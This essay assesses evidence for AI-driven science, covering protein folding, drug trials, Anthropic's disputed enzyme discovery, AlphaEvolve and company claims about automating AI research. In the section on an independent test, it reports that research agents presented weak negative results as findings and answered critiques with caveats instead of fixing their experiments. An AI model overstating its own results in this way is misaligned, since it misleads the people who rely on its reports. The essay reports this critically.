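AI's best-established success outside mathematics, predicting the shapes of proteins, predates the language models that produced the proofs of 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which entrants receive proteins' amino-acid sequences and predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Most of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results, and DeepMind later released predictions for some 200 million proteins.

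Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. Kitano's target for 2050 has not yet been met, because he wanted a machine that makes such discoveries autonomously, and Hassabis and Jumper won for building a tool to solve a problem that people had chosen.

AlphaFold doesn't show whether forecasters' timelines were too long, because AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 about the Putnam competition but not about proteins.

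### AI-discovered drugs in late trials

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along in trials than any other drug with a claim to be AI-discovered. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive the inflammation. World Pharma Today reports that in two late-stage studies, more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The studies also met all 44 secondary goals, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*. Chu (2026), in *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, reported that the drug then beat Sotyktu, an approved pill with the same target.

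AI contributed less to zasocitinib than to the proofs. AI did not discover its target, which is the same protein blocked by Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that US regulators approved in 2022. The chemists who designed zasocitinib combined machine learning with physical simulations of how molecules bind, so some people wouldn't call it an AI discovery.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a stronger claim but is further from approval. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine (2026) credits AI with choosing the target, a protein called TNIK, and designing the molecule. The company tested the drug in 71 patients, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common as with a placebo.

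PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The gap of about 119 millilitres is promising, but the trial mainly tested safety, and its three dose groups and placebo group had only about 18 patients each. The next trial, which began in July 2026, will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks.

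LEAP's median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, which may be too high. As of late July 2026, Takeda had not yet submitted its data on zasocitinib to the US regulator, according to AJMC (2026), and a standard review takes about a year. Zasocitinib is therefore unlikely to earn much in 2027. Sotyktu sold only $246 million even in its second full year.

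Another difficulty is that LEAP's definition requires a use of AI that would probably have been impossible with 2022 systems. Insilico had begun testing rentosertib in people by early 2022, and zasocitinib had completed a mid-stage trial by the end of that year. On a strict reading, neither drug would count, however well it sold. On a looser reading, rentosertib could help decide the 2030 question, for which the median expert gave 5%, but only if regulators approve it in 2029 or 2030. Nobody can score the 2030 or 2040 forecast yet, and good trial results in 2026 are only indirect evidence about them.

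### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 Claude agents went through more than 200,000 known examples in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20.

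One agent reading raw DNA noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They argue that ordinary search software misses such patterns because it sorts sequences by features chosen in advance. A human expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences. In laboratory tests, they found that the virus makes separate pieces of RNA from the repeats during infection.

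The enzyme was already known, so Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a partner gene. The company acknowledges in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the system's function is still unknown, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. No journal had reviewed the work. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but preliminary and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

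Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had studied the same system for four years and had found the repeats and the partner gene more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published these findings but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those conversations. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them.

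If Anthropic is right, the search is good evidence of what Claude can do even though people found the result first, because an independent rediscovery takes the same skill as a discovery. Claude may have needed much less skill if Mestre's suspicion is right. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the training data, and Anthropic hasn't published the exact prompts it used. A forecasting question about "a new discovery by AI" would also have to specify whether a finding counts as new when another group already has the same result but hasn't published it.

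### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms by writing programs and testing them. A search works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some high-scoring programs from its collection and shows them to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
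3. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program.
4. AlphaEvolve adds promising programs to the collection, where they become material for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that needs 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of smaller blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

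Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because the method is used repeatedly on smaller and smaller blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it is used at five levels, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It isn't necessarily 10% faster in practice, because computers also spend time on additions and moving data.

Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Outsiders can't check that figure, though they can verify the matrix method by multiplying out the formulas. The ESPAI didn't ask about finding a new algorithm, so neither result shows whether its respondents' forecasts were right.

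### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, in October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI two goals. By September 2026 it was to have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can handle clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

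OpenAI gives plenty of evidence that its researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. But eight hours of agent work count as a day even if the agent fails. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter was running more experiments than ever, but acknowledges that its computing power had grown too.

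Success rates on individual tasks are more informative. They rose between January and July 2026, though OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction. But the definition doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI was likely to meet such a loose definition, since it wrote the definition and judged the result itself.

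OpenAI's 2028 goal, a system that advances deep learning under human supervision, is harder to meet. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue. The goal is also no easier to score, because it has no resolution criteria. OpenAI and its critics could look at the same system in March 2028 and disagree about whether it is an automated researcher.

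### Anthropic's index

Anthropic has published a figure with a more explicit method. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

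*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

A model that rates its own contribution may overrate it, but a constant bias wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The threshold might explain part of the rise. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them up to AL4 at once.

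The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude's 26% of the work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, the staff would finish the same work 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or lower, because people have to supervise it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence outside guess that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, and disputes a suggested figure of four times.

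Researchers outside the AI companies currently depend almost entirely on what those companies choose to release for evidence about automated AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### An independent test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents that didn't rely on AI companies' own measurements. The team took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given one of the questions, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

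The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results, and presented these as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

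The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. So AI could recognise the problems to some extent, and the agents failed mainly at deciding what to do about them.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models. Neither model they used was the one that solved Navier–Stokes.

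This is close to a direct test of one of the ESPAI's milestones, writing a machine-learning paper that a leading conference could accept, which respondents forecast for 2042. The agents of mid-2026 failed it. Yet in 2025 ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper from an AI system called Zochi, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. One acceptance isn't strong evidence of skill, because papers are easy to generate and reviewing is inconsistent. If fifty machine-written papers each had a 5% chance of acceptance, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would be accepted.

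AI has come closer to replicating a study, a milestone respondents expected in 2035. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that systems went from reproducing about 20% of the results on one test in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. But the test supplies the original code and data, which makes it easier than replicating a study from the paper alone.

| Claim | Who measured it | Outside check |
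|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold predicts protein shapes accurately | The organisers of CASP | Yes, in a blind contest |
| Zasocitinib clears psoriasis | Takeda | Regulators had yet to review the data in July 2026 |
| Claude discovered the ART system | Anthropic | No peer review; Mestre disputes the priority |
| AlphaEvolve saves a multiplication | Google DeepMind | Yes; anyone can multiply out the formulas |
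| OpenAI has an automated research intern | OpenAI | None |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater | None |
| Agents can't yet answer open research questions well | Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors graded the work, but only two papers |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own claims about AI research are much more favourable than the one independent test, by Kirgis and colleagues. The two may still be consistent, because the companies counted tasks that people had already defined, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole project.

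### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, as quoted by thezvi, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. On this argument, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, should work for any task with a reliable test that is easy to run, such as making code run faster.

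Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, was sceptical about AI in 2025. He now thinks it may bring forward scientific breakthroughs that researchers had expected to take decades, according to Globes, an Israeli newspaper relaying a BBC interview. He compares mathematics to the canary in a coal mine.

*Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that AI's mathematical ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. People who expect AI's abilities to spread more slowly can cite the need for clinical trials, laboratory experiments and judgement in choosing a good question.

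Clinical trials are the clearest obstacle. Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic, whose company has an incentive to promise more, said that AI can't speed them up, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes 10.5, the average LEAP gave its panelists. If AI found the molecule in a day, patients would wait 10.5 years instead of 14.5. AI could help more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, but it would take years of trials to find out whether it had.

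Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an attempt to use Claude to design small proteins that stick to 15 targets. Many drugs work by sticking to a target in this way. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90% for one target to zero for another. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%, and two outside firms made and tested the proteins. This is better evidence than most company claims, but Anthropic chose the targets, and researchers had already studied most of them extensively.

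The physical tests still took weeks. A laboratory that needs three weeks per round gets about 17 rounds a year, while a proof checker can reject thousands of attempts in a day. Laboratories can partly make up for the slow pace by testing many designs at once. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two firms, proposes connecting AI to automated laboratories so that the AI can learn from each round. This plan would also bring the firm business.

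AlphaFold avoided the delay in another way, by learning from slow experiments that had already been done. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had determined over half a century. AI may advance quickly in other fields with large stores of reliable results, but most fields lack them.

Yudkowsky and the sceptics disagree most sharply about AI research, where only some of the work is easy to test. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. Their own agents failed when they had to decide which evidence would answer a question and when to start again. These results fit Yudkowsky's claim about what AI can test, but they give little support to the idea that AI can already do the rest of a researcher's job.

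Arguably, AI companies need only higher scores, not papers that a conference would accept. If enough of the work consists of trying changes and measuring the results, agents could speed up progress without good judgement about which questions to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, and says that computing power also limits progress. The overall speedup would depend on how much of the work is hard to automate, which nobody has measured.

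Future results could distinguish the two views. If skill at mathematics carries over broadly, newer models should do much better when Kirgis and colleagues repeat their test, even though nobody can score research questions automatically. If it carries over only to tasks that are easy to check, agents will keep setting records on tasks with fixed scoring while experts keep rejecting their papers. In medicine, the most useful evidence will come from the second phase of trials, which shows whether a drug helps patients. When LEAP asked its panel, about 40% of AI-discovered molecules had passed that phase, the same as for other drugs. A clearly higher rate among molecules designed since 2022 would suggest that AI had become better at choosing what to test.
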